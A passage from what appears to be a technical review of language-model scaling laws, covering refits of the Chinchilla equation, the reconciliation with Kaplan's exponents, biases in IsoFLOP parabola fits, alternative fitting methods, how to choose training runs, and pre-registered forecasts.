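The optimal model under the refitted equation is almost exactly the one DeepMind built, with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. This result also matches Approaches 1 and 2, so the earlier disagreement came from how the equation was fitted, not from the equation itself. The equation predicts these runs reasonably well. In *Skaling*, its average error was 1.2 per cent on larger models in the recovered data that were withheld from fitting.

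The five omitted runs matter more than Besiroglu and colleagues suggest. Including them raises β to 0.452 and makes B almost impossible to estimate (12,530, with a standard error of 61,650). Their table gives 0.512 as the exponent for the best model size, but the α and β printed beside it imply 0.57. Those constants also imply about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute budget, not the 25.6 they report. The close agreement with Chinchilla therefore apparently depends on omitting these runs, though their criticism of the published fit does not.

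There is no settled rule for which runs to exclude from a fit. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits another equation to the same 245 runs after dropping the ten with the least data, on the grounds that very short runs do not yet follow the power law. Ten was chosen because it gave the smallest uncertainty, and choosing the cutoff this way tends to make the final error bars too narrow.

### An optimizer that stopped too early

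Rounding caused most of the visible misfit. At 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 for β instead of 0.2849 makes the data term about 13 per cent too large. Besiroglu and colleagues measured the fit by log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve makes the observed losses more probable. The log-likelihood was 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. Rounding explains nearly nine tenths of the gap between the rounded constants and the refit, but the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

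The rest came from the optimizer. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of summing them. The same constants minimize the sum and the average, but L-BFGS stops once its progress falls below a preset threshold. With δ = 0.001, a 1 per cent error in a run's predicted loss adds a penalty of only about 0.00001, and averaging divides that by several hundred. L-BFGS therefore stopped before it reached the minimum.

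The optimizer's early stopping also explains the narrow published error bars, which had first made Besiroglu and colleagues suspicious. The Chinchilla paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size, while Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80 per cent interval about 50 times wider. Since error bars shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would have needed around 600,000 training runs. During the bootstrap, the optimizer had stopped early on every resampled data set, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and seemed very precise.

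After the first version of the critique appeared in April 2024, the original authors confirmed the averaging error. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, explained publicly that the error had also caused the narrow intervals, and the second version of the critique includes this explanation.

Mlodozeniec and Frei may have had the same problem. Their standard fits also missed the minimum, and they too describe averaging the penalty and leaving the optimizer's stopping settings at their defaults. Early stopping would be the obvious cause to check, though they don't say whether it contributed.

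### Parameters that Kaplan left out

Correcting Approach 3 sharpened the conflict with Kaplan and colleagues, because all three DeepMind estimates were now about 0.5. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the conflict to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues excluded and DeepMind included.

The number of embedding parameters is the vocabulary size times the width of the network. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, its other parameters increase with the cube of the width. Pearce and Song therefore write the total as

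N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where N now excludes embeddings. DeepMind's list of models gives ω ≈ 47,500. By this formula, embeddings make up 83 per cent of a model with 1 million other parameters, half of one with about 10 million, and under 5 per cent of one with a billion.

They then substituted this total into DeepMind's equation and solved for the best N, with compute also counted without embeddings. The best N no longer follows a power law in compute. In very small models the total grows only as N^(1/3), so the size term falls with an exponent of α/3 instead of α. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α/3+β)), which is C^0.76 with the refitted constants. In very large models the embeddings add little to the total, and the exponent returns to 0.51. Between these extremes, the exponent first rises slightly above 0.76 and then falls.

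Pearce and Song imitated the earlier study by using the equation to simulate training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitting one power law to the lowest losses. They obtained an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the published ones. In a similar simulation, they fitted a curve with no loss floor and obtained a compute exponent for the loss of 0.066 to 0.069, fairly close to Kaplan's uncorrected 0.057.

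The simulation applies DeepMind's equation to models tens of thousands of times smaller than any in DeepMind's grid, where it may not hold. Pearce and Song also tested the idea on real models, training five tiny networks (0.8 to 4.6 million parameters) on book passages of only 16 tokens. From these runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

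### From 0.86 to 0.50 in training experiments

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the OpenAI result with new training runs, then made one correction at a time until they obtained DeepMind's. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, and used IsoFLOP curves to estimate the best model size at each of up to 12 compute budgets.

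They started with an exponent higher than 0.73 because that figure already includes Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size. Without the correction, Kaplan's exponent was 0.88. The table shows how the exponent for the best model size changed as they added each correction. The last column gives the range of the best tokens-per-parameter ratio across budgets.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
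|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned by model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The final layer turns the network's internal state into a score for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. This takes a lot of computation, whereas looking up an embedding takes almost none, but Kaplan and colleagues left the final layer out of their compute count. The omission understates a model's size and compute by the same proportion, roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. On a logarithmic plot of best model size against compute, it shifts each point along a line of slope 1 and shifts the small models furthest, which pulls the fitted slope up towards 1.

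Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, that was at least as many tokens as the whole run should have used, so they had to train for longer than would otherwise have been best to get past the warmup. This made small compute budgets seem to need a lot of data. The best number of tokens therefore seemed to grow slowly as the budget rose, with most of the extra compute going to larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

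The last problem was the use of a single batch size of half a million tokens, which would let the best small models train for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates on models of up to 108 million parameters, then extrapolated the trends to larger models. Their smallest model used batches about a thirtieth the size of their largest model's. Because small batches give noisier gradients, they also had to adjust how the AdamW optimizer averages gradients.

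How much of the change is attributed to each correction depends partly on the order in which the corrections are applied. In a separate experiment, they kept the tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the incomplete compute count, and obtained 0.72, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's correction for batch size therefore seems to have worked much as intended, and the compute count and the warmup account for the rest of the discrepancy.

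This is better evidence than Pearce and Song's simulation because the runs are real and used about as much compute as Kaplan's. The two accounts agree about the direction of the counting error but not its size. The error moved the exponent by 0.25 in the tiny models and by about 0.15 in the larger ones, as expected if it fades with scale. Pearce and Song reached 0.73 without including the warmup problem mainly because they were trying to match the figure already corrected for batch size.

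Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased their results towards that ratio. They consider this unlikely, because the small models that most needed tuning had originally done relatively well on long runs. To test their loss curve, they trained one larger model, with 901 million parameters and about three times their previous highest budget, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. Extrapolated more than 20,000-fold in compute to Chinchilla's budget, their exponent also predicts an optimal model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. However, nobody has shown that the size DeepMind chose was optimal.

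The training text may also affect the exponent. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the high quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection, and suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on some of the text more than once.

### The disputed role of learning-rate decay

Porian and colleagues also tested Hoffmann's explanation for the discrepancy, that Kaplan had not matched learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Matching the decay lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final setup reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. They conclude that careful decay is not essential to Hoffmann's result.

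Later summaries differ on this point. *(Mis)Fitting* mistakenly lists learning-rate decay among the causes that Porian and colleagues identified. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, correctly list the final layer, the warmup and the tuning. Warmup and decay are easy to confuse because both are part of the learning-rate schedule. If DeepMind's explanation is read broadly enough to include warmup, it was half right, but the experiment DeepMind offered as evidence varied only the decay.

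Pearce and Song also found that learning-rate decay had little effect in their tiny models. With a well-chosen learning rate, the exponent was 0.49 without decay, 0.46 with one decay schedule per model size and 0.49 with six. Using the same learning rate for every model raised the exponent to 0.58.

### Refits on three data sets

Both explanations concern how researchers trained the models and counted their size. *(Mis)Fitting* also varies the analysis after training, using three sets of runs: the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and new runs with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Nearly every choice changed the predicted optimum, some much more than others.

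The survey first fit the scaling law using the best learning rate for each combination of model size and data, then repeated the fit with a single rate for all models. The predicted optimum changed dramatically. The single rate that brought the result closest to DeepMind's was 0.004, which was the best rate for the smallest model but four times the best rate for the largest. Agreement with DeepMind's result is therefore poor evidence that a study was done well.

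Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters shifted the results substantially. The range of tokens per parameter also had a clear effect. Above 10^22 FLOPs, a fit to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimum below 18, while a fit to runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. A grid that covers only one side of the optimum therefore tends to confirm its designers' assumptions about where the optimum lies.

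A fit can also be unreliable when the grid of training runs keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant. If every model has 20 tokens per parameter, A/N^α and B/D^β are both power laws in N, and the fit cannot determine how much each term contributes to the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares grids in which N and D rise together against grids in which they do not. On Wikipedia text, the fitted value of A was 4.26 million with the first kind of grid and 239 with the second.

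Adding losses from mid-training checkpoints often brought the fit closer to DeepMind's law and sometimes made it more stable, but the effect depended on the other choices.

The fitted law can depend on where the search starts. On the recovered data, a search that started at DeepMind's published constants ended almost exactly there, although the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit. On the runs of Porian and colleagues, four of the five starting methods agreed. On the new models, the full grid often gave the law furthest from DeepMind's. That distance does not make the full grid a worse method, because the grid is meant to find the lowest penalty.

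Replacing the Huber penalty with squared or absolute error changed the result less than most other choices did, but the recommended sizes still covered a wide range. Many of the optimizers gave similar results, and the others showed no clear pattern.

When the fitted equation forced α and β to be equal, which makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters constant, all three data sets gave results close to DeepMind's law. When the exponents could differ, only the runs of Porian and colleagues did. The recovered data may have missed the law partly because the fit included the five unusual runs, since the survey describes using all 245.

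The survey's attempt to fit Kaplan's joint equation is less informative. The fit always implied that the best number of training examples was one, which the researchers attribute partly to missing details in the original paper. A simpler explanation is that the survey's code may have inverted the fractions, as its printed equation does. With the fractions inverted, the formula could match falling losses only with a negative exponent, and its optimum would then put the whole budget into either parameters or data.

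### Wrong parameter counts and the ratio of 20

Schaeffer and colleagues reach a reassuring conclusion, even though they found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's list of 50 models do not match the dimensions given beside them. A standard formula gives a lower count for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and up to 15.2 per cent. A modified formula, with five attention matrices per layer instead of four, reproduces 44 of the 50 published counts.

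Refitting the equation with each version of the counts, using Besiroglu and colleagues' code, did not significantly change any of the five constants, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio was slightly steadier with counts from the standard formula, falling by 0.6 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.2 for the published counts.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the optimal tokens-per-parameter ratio by the same amount at every compute budget, because the coefficient A absorbs the factor and the exponents stay the same. Random errors mostly widened the uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters had a larger effect, because it changes small models proportionally much more than large ones. As the added number went from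 about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48.

They describe this as withstanding sizable perturbations, which overstates its robustness. If β stays near 0.37, those values of α imply that the best model size grows at rates ranging from C^0.65 to C^0.43. At C^0.65, the best number of tokens per parameter halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The largest shifts are extreme, since the smallest model has only 42 million parameters. But leaving out the embeddings is the same kind of error, and Pearce and Song had shown that it could produce most of Kaplan's result.

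The study therefore supports only the claim that the discrepancies in DeepMind's list do not matter. It uses the same recovered runs and the same equation throughout, so it cannot show that the ratio holds for other text or at larger scales. Besiroglu and colleagues found that even their corrected fit allowed 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOPs and above. At 10^26 FLOPs, that means a model with about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

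### How the advice outlived the equation

The published equation was wrong, and used alone it gives about 60 to 90 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute budget. The advice to use 20 tokens per parameter held up partly because it did not depend on that equation. Approaches 1 and 2 identify the model size with the lowest loss at each budget, so an error in fitting E, A, B, α and β cannot affect them.

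There is also a mathematical reason why many wrong loss curves give the right split. The best split depends only on which model has the lowest loss, so it stays the same under any change that keeps the models in the same order. For example, E can take any value, and A and B can both double, without changing the split. In the *Skaling* equation, changing the outer power k while holding the other constants fixed alters every predicted loss, but the sum inside the brackets is still smallest at the same N.

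Estimated exponents can stay nearly the same even when the loss or the quality of the fit changes. Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, including at their larger budgets, but barely changed the exponent for the best model size. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the additive equation fitted the recovered runs worse than the alternatives they tried, but its exponents of 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for data agreed fairly well with those from the better fits.

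Mistakes in splitting compute between model size and training data raise the loss very little. According to the refitted equation, training the 40-billion-parameter model recommended by the unrounded published constants, instead of the optimal 72-billion-parameter model, would raise the loss by only about 0.003 at Gopher's compute budget. The two equations' predictions of Chinchilla's own loss, 1.92 and 1.97, differ by about 15 times as much. At 10^26 FLOPs, the published constants predict a loss of about 1.79, which is below the refitted equation's floor of 1.82 for any amount of compute.

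The faulty constants are more likely to mislead anyone who used the published equation for other purposes. For example, a company that expects to serve a model to many users may prefer a smaller one trained for longer, and it needs the whole loss curve to choose the size and training length. Besiroglu and colleagues list a study of this trade-off by Sardana and Frankle among those that relied on the faulty constants. They also list several studies by their own organization, Epoch AI, including one that estimated an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

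## Simulations and error analyses of the fitting procedure

Besiroglu and colleagues could show that one set of constants fitted the Chinchilla runs better than another, but not how close either set was to the truth, because nobody knows the true exponents for real language models. In a simulation, the researcher picks the constants, computes the losses they imply, and checks whether a fitting method recovers the constants. If the method fails on losses without noise, the error comes from the method itself, and training more runs of the same kind will not remove it. The researcher can then add noise to measure how much further error comes from chance.

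### Parabolas on noise-free data

Approach 2 was unaffected by the faulty published constants, but it has an error of its own. Czech and colleagues used the additive equation to generate noiseless losses at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs, with 15 model sizes per budget centred exactly on the best one. With α and β both set to 0.31, Approach 2 recovered the best allocation almost perfectly. With the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, it found the right growth rate for the number of tokens but the wrong number of tokens at every budget.

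The reason is that an IsoFLOP curve is not a parabola. Let u = ln(N/N*), where N* is the best model size for the budget. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the additive equation and expanding around u = 0 gives, up to a constant factor:

L − L_min ∝ u²/2 − (α − β)·u³/6 + …

The cubic term is zero only if α = β. When α is larger than β, the loss rises more steeply for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola is symmetric, so the minimum of the best-fitting one is shifted towards larger models, where the loss is flatter. For 15 evenly spaced sizes from N*/k to k·N*, the shift in ln N* is about 0.114·(α − β)·(ln k)².

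This formula contains α, β and the width of the grid but not the compute budget, so every estimated optimum is wrong by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope, so the fit gives the correct exponent but the wrong intercept.

The shift grows with the square of the grid's logarithmic width. With the Chinchilla exponents, Czech and colleagues report a relative error in the logarithm of the intercept of 0.3 per cent for a grid from half to twice the best size, and 4.1 per cent for one from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. The wider grid's token estimate is 5.1 per cent too low. It is 23 per cent too low with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, whose ratio is at the upper end of published values.

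Errors of this size waste little compute because the loss is flat near the optimum. The wasted share is roughly (α + β)·u²/2, or under 0.1 per cent for the 5.1 per cent error and about 2 per cent for the 23 per cent error. If this were the only problem with Approach 2, few developers would need to worry about it.

### Grids centred in the wrong place

Experimenters do not know the best model size in advance, so they must guess where to centre each grid. Czech and colleagues simulated bad guesses with α = β, which removes the error just described. When they centred every grid on three times the best number of tokens, Approach 2 overestimated the best number by the same factor at every budget. The exponent was again correct. Narrow grids now did worse than wide ones, because a narrow grid in the wrong place has few points near the true minimum. A developer therefore cannot avoid both errors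 by changing the grid width.

The fitted exponent itself becomes biased when guesses of the optimum get worse as compute grows. In another simulation, the grid was centred on the optimum at the smallest budget, but its centre drifted to three times the optimum at the largest. For a very narrow grid, this raises the fitted exponent for tokens from 0.5 to about 0.504. Even this small bias produces an error that grows with the extrapolation factor. When the researchers combined the drift with the strongly unequal exponents, the predicted number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs was up to 35 per cent too high.

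The published IsoFLOP curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and the DeepSeek models appear to have off-centre grids, and the offset seems to change with the compute budget. Czech and colleagues judged this by eye and did not estimate the error in each study, because real grids do not drift as regularly as the ones in their simulations.

### The cost for Llama 3

To quantify the problem, they recovered the IsoFLOP points from a figure in Meta's report on Llama 3. They fitted these points with Approach 2 and got an exponent of 0.537 for tokens, the same as Meta's. They then fitted the additive equation directly, as in Approach 3, and compared the two approaches' recommendations at 3.8×10^25 FLOPs, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model.

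Approach 2 recommended about 60 per cent more tokens than the direct fit, and so a smaller model. If the direct fit is right, a well-balanced run could reach the same loss as one that follows Approach 2 with 6.5 per cent less compute. Czech and colleagues value the saving at $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. That figure looks too low. At their price of $2 per chip-hour, it implies that each H100 chip sustains nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second, which is about its full peak for ordinary 16-bit training, but they say they assumed half the peak.

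The 6.5 per cent is also a gap between two extrapolations, not a measured loss. The largest budget in the Llama 3 grid was 10^22 FLOPs, so both recommendations require extrapolating by a factor of 3,800, and nobody has trained the alternative model. The simulations explain little of the gap. Approach 2 wasted only 0.2 per cent when the researchers tested it on artificial data generated from the fitted Llama 3 equation, with a narrow grid and the threefold drift.

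Cleaning the data gave better evidence that the grids cause the problem. The researchers removed points far to one side of a curve's minimum and dropped budgets whose curves had no clear minimum. The two methods then agreed almost exactly on Llama 3. On the Chinchilla runs, the same cleaning cut the estimated waste from 37.9 to 12.5 per cent, so the methods still disagreed considerably. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the direct fit, since a few unusual runs can greatly change the constants fitted to those data.

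The waste could be larger for models that handle several kinds of data, where α and β often differ more. Simulations based on published equations gave 8.0 per cent for an audio-and-text model and 10.1 per cent for a sparse multimodal model. The waste is hardly relevant to many smaller commercial models, because developers deliberately train them on more data than the compute-optimal amount.

### Searching over two constants instead of five

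Czech and colleagues found that Approach 2 uses data less efficiently than a direct fit of all five constants. Even with equal exponents and perfectly centred grids, where Approach 2 has no bias, the variance of its exponent was about eight times that of a direct fit, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs for the same precision. Many researchers prefer Approach 2 because they consider the direct fit unstable and wasteful of data.

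The concern about stability is better founded. On noise-free data from the surface with strongly unequal exponents, the fitting error curved about 3.5×10^11 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. The flat directions correspond almost entirely to A and B. An optimizer can therefore converge on α and β, then stop while A and B are still wrong because the error is barely falling. This helps explain the early stopping in DeepMind's fit.

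Their replacement, called variable projection, searches only over α and β. Once these are fixed, N^(-α) and D^(-β) are known numbers and the predicted loss is a linear function of E, A and B, so ordinary linear least squares gives their best values directly. The program tries a 32 by 32 grid of values for α and β, solves for the other three constants at each point, and refines the best pair with a local search. The ratio of curvatures falls from 3.5×10^11 to about 11 in this two-dimensional search. Their version can also require E, A and B to be non-negative.

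Czech and colleagues compared five methods on 9,216 noisy data sets each, again with strongly unequal exponents and drifting grids. The worst estimate from Approach 2 missed the exponent for model size by 716 per cent. A direct fit from a single random starting point missed by up to 296 per cent, the procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues by up to 44 per cent, and variable projection by up to 34 per cent. The last two had similar typical errors. This stress test used only two to four budgets and noise of 0.05 to 0.2 in the loss, compared with the 0.01 to 0.05 they found in real experiments. The results are a good reason to avoid single starting points, but they only weakly support abandoning the Hoffmann procedure.

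Variable projection minimizes squared errors in the loss itself, so it loses the Huber function's protection against outliers. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that variable projection does not work directly with the usual Huber penalty on logarithms, which extrapolates better in their informal experience.

All these simulations also assume that the additive equation is true, which favours any method that fits it. The equation only approximates real runs. When *Skaling* held out the 112 high-compute runs of the Farseer grid, the additive equation's average error was 3.9 times that of the paper's own equation. Its error was largest, at about 3.5 per cent, in the middle third of runs by tokens per parameter, where the compute-optimal models lie. Approach 2 needs only a smooth curve with a minimum at each budget, so it may lose less accuracy than a direct fit when the equation is wrong. Barkeshli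 and colleagues avoid both assumptions by finding the minimum on a surface fitted by a small neural network, though they usually had to choose by hand which budgets to keep before fitting the final power law.

### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even a well-optimized direct fit produces only one curve, although others may fit the same runs about as well. Statisticians call the existence of many almost equally good fits the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

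Two synthetic curves from Mlodozeniec and Frei fit almost equally well but differ by a factor of 74.6 in compute at 300 times the largest budget. Both are power laws plus a constant, fitted to ten losses at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs with 2 per cent random noise. Their penalties differ by less than 0.12 per cent, and both are within 1 per cent of the lowest possible penalty.

Ten data points are far too few to distinguish between fits whose penalties differ by 1 per cent. If the penalty were a sum of squares, this gap would change the log-likelihood by about 0.05, while a 95 per cent confidence interval for one quantity usually allows a change of up to 1.9. The 74.6-fold difference is thus ordinary statistical uncertainty, which forecasters omit when they report only the best fit.

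The example is also extreme. The researchers deliberately made the true curve ambiguous by joining a power law with an exponent of 0.47 to one with an exponent of 0.33. The simulated loss falls about thirtyfold over the measured range, which no language-model loss does. Because the true curve has a bend, the fitted equation has the wrong form. At 300 times the largest budget, the near-optimal fits predict losses between 0.12 and 0.24, but the formula that generated the data gives 0.045. The predictions are all much too high because the bend looks like the approach to a floor, which the true curve does not have. The range of predictions from all good fits of one equation can therefore be very wide and still exclude the true value.

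The 14- to 146-fold ranges in compute in the opening section come from four grids of real training runs: 123 Chinchilla runs, 133 Llama 3 runs, 149 runs from Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and 81 runs from the open Delphi project. The researchers found the highest and lowest forecasts by local search, which can miss the extremes, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

However, the ranges include every curve that matches the standard procedure's penalty, which was 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum, so they do not measure how ambiguous the data are. With about 130 runs and the same sum-of-squares approximation, an excess of 2 per cent lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.3, which is too little to reject those fits. An excess of 180 per cent lowers it by about 67, so the range includes curves that can be firmly rejected.

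More starting points usually narrowed the ranges, though on Llama 3 a grid of only 32 starts found a better fit than the standard grid of 3,125. Nobody has computed the ranges that would remain on the four real grids after perfect optimization. The 14- and 146-fold figures are good evidence that the standard procedure leaves forecasts poorly determined, but they do not show how much of this is due to the optimizer and how much to the data.

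### Ruling out whole regions of constants

A local search gives no proof that it has found the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei obtained their lower bounds on the penalty with *branch and bound*, which eliminates whole regions of possible constants at once.

1. Rewrite each power-law term as c·r^s, where r = e^(-α) and s is the logarithm of the scale divided by the smallest scale in the data. Since s is never negative, raising E, c or r can only raise the predicted loss or leave it unchanged.
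2. Take a box, meaning a range for each constant. The lowest values in the box give the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest values give the highest.
3. If a measured loss lies outside that interval, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Adding up the penalties for these unavoidable misses gives a lower bound for the box.
4. Discard the box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise cut it in half and repeat, until no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

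A variant finds the highest forecast among all good fits. At each step, it examines the box with the highest possible prediction at the target scale, and it stops when every curve in that box fits well enough.

The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of constants. For the three-constant curve in the synthetic example, computing each end of the range took at most 45 seconds per budget. For the five-constant equation, finding a nearly optimal fit was practical, but proving a range of forecasts at a tight tolerance took too much computation, so the real grids have only local-search ranges. The guarantee also covers only the chosen equation, the chosen limits on its constants and the losses as measured. It does not account for how the losses would vary with the random seed.

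### How one bad run changes a forecast

Seeds, poor tuning and short test sets all put errors into the measured losses. Lourie and colleagues work out what such an error does to a forecast in the simplest case, a straight line fitted to the logarithms. Let u be the logarithm of scale and y the logarithm of the loss, measured at K scales. The least-squares forecast at a new scale u* is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weight on run j is:

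h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

Here ū is the average of the u_j, and S is the sum of the squared distances (u_j − ū)². If y_j is wrong by ε, the forecast is wrong by h_j·ε. The first part of the weight is the same for every run, because an error in any run shifts the whole line a little. The second part comes from tilting the line. Its size grows with the distances of both the run and the target from ū, and it is zero for a run at ū.

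For four runs, each with ten times the scale of the one before, the formula gives these changes in the forecast, in per cent, when one measured loss is 1 per cent too high:

| Run with the error | 10 times beyond the largest run | 100 times beyond | 1,000 times beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Second | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Third | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Largest | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.6 |

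An error in the largest run affects the forecast most. An error in the smallest run has the second-largest effect in all but the shortest forecast. The spacing between runs also matters. If each run had only twice the scale of the one before, a 1 per cent error in the largest would already change a forecast at ten times that run's scale by 1.7 per cent.

These numbers are modest because a straight line has no floor to estimate. A small calculation shows that fits with an unknown floor need not behave similarly, though Lourie and colleagues suggest that they can. The calculation uses three exact points from Curve 1 in the opening section, at x = 1, 3.2 and 10, with one of them raised by 0.5 per cent, to forecast the loss at x = 1,000.

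| Point raised by 0.5% | Change in forecast, straight line | Change in forecast, power law plus a constant |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | −1.1% | +1.7% |
| x = 3.2 | +0.2% | −6.2% |
| x = 10 | +1.4% | +3.6% |

When the fitted equation includes a floor, an error in the middle point distorts the forecast most, because the estimate of the floor depends on how far the middle of the curve lies below a line between its ends. An error in the smallest run shifts the forecast in the opposite direction from the shift it causes in a straight-line fit. The straight-line fit is less sensitive to errors, but it omits the floor, so its forecast is far too low even without added errors. The rule that errors at the ends matter most therefore holds for pure power laws, or when the floor is already known.

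Experiments by Lourie and colleagues show the same weakness. They fitted the additive equation to separate samples of 128 runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. They also compared two placements of a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady size. When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves implied that placing the layers after each block would eventually perform better, but with a shared floor, placing them before each block stayed ahead. The measured runs favoured placing them before each block, and the researchers trusted those runs over the extrapolation.

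### Choosing which runs to train

If some runs affect the forecast more than others, a laboratory should spend more of its budget on those runs. Lourie and colleagues combine the weights h_j with a formula for tuning. When a researcher tries M random combinations of settings, the expected gap between the best result and the best achievable loss shrinks roughly as M^(-2/γ), where γ is the effective number of settings that matter. They found that γ falls towards one as models grow. By the formula, 14 trials with γ = 1 are as good as 100 with γ = 2 or 858 with γ = 3.

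They then minimize the total error in the forecast for a fixed compute budget. In their example, a run at each of the four scales uses 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute, respectively, and the target lies one step beyond the largest scale. The largest scale should receive about three times as much compute as the next largest, spread over slightly fewer runs. The smallest gets many runs, and the second smallest, whose weight is zero, gets only one. The researchers have not tested this plan. Its weights also come from the straight line, so a laboratory that needs to estimate the floor would be unwise to neglect the middle of its range.

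In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) choose runs one at a time, using the results so far to decide on the next. Their method starts with a list of possible runs and their costs, trains a few of the cheapest, and then repeats three steps.

1. Fit the chosen equation from 64 starting points and keep the distinct solutions that fit well, each with a weight and its own margin of error.
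2. For every untrained run on the list, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty in forecasts for the large target runs. This uncertainty has two parts, the margin of error around each solution and the disagreement between solutions.
3. Divide the expected reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4, and train the run with the highest score.

This method differs from classical experimental design, which usually works from a single best fit, because it includes the second part of the uncertainty. When two solutions give similar predictions for the small runs but different ones for the large runs, the method favours a run within the budget that would distinguish between them.

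If x is the cost of a run, a single run at x = 100 separates Curves 1 and 2 about as well as 34 repeated runs at x = 3, for about the same total cost. The large run can also show that both curves are wrong, an advantage this calculation ignores.

Li and colleagues tested the method on eight collections of existing runs, using 65 equations that covered topics such as vocabulary size, data mixtures and learning rates. It did better than choosing runs at random, always choosing the run that needed the least compute, or using either of two classical designs. With about 10 per cent of the total training compute, its forecasts for the held-out large runs were often nearly as accurate as those from a fit to every run. In one example, it used less than 1 per cent of the compute to find a good learning rate and batch size for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

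The savings are relative to grids that other researchers had already designed and trained, some with far more runs than a fit needs. The collection on learning rates and batch sizes, for example, has 2,702 candidate runs for equations with about 20 constants. Matching the full fit is also of limited value where that fit predicts poorly. The method trains runs one after another, which takes longer than training them in parallel, so a laboratory with many idle chips may prefer a fixed grid. It also scores each run by how well the run separates solutions of one equation, so it does not specifically select runs that would expose a fault in the equation itself.

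## Forecasts made before the large run was trained

Well-chosen small runs can improve a forecast, but only a larger run can test it. Researchers who already know the large run's loss when they make the forecast can keep adjusting the fit until it looks good, without meaning to deceive anyone. Cortes and colleagues avoided this in 1993 by predicting the error of their digit classifier before training it on the full data set. Since 2023, developers of language models have done the same at far larger scales, and one reported an error of 0.2 per cent.

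### What each kind of test leaves open

| Kind of test | What researchers can still choose once they know the result |
|---|---|
| Held-out run: the large run exists, and the fit leaves it out | The equation, the fitting method, which runs to exclude and where to split the data |
| Internal forecast: made before the result, published after it | Which forecasts to report, and what to call accurate |
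| Registered forecast: placed on a dated public record before the result | Which attempt at the run counts, and how much publicity a miss gets |

*Skaling* tested its equation on held-out runs with up to 25 billion parameters, but with this design researchers can still revise an equation that predicts the held-out runs badly. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the researchers fitted a law to runs of up to 10^20 FLOPs, froze its constants and then trained larger models. The predictions were within 0.5 per cent of the measured losses, and the average error of 0.32 per cent was about the same as for the fitted runs. The equation includes the learning rate and batch size, so each forecast applied to the settings used in that run.

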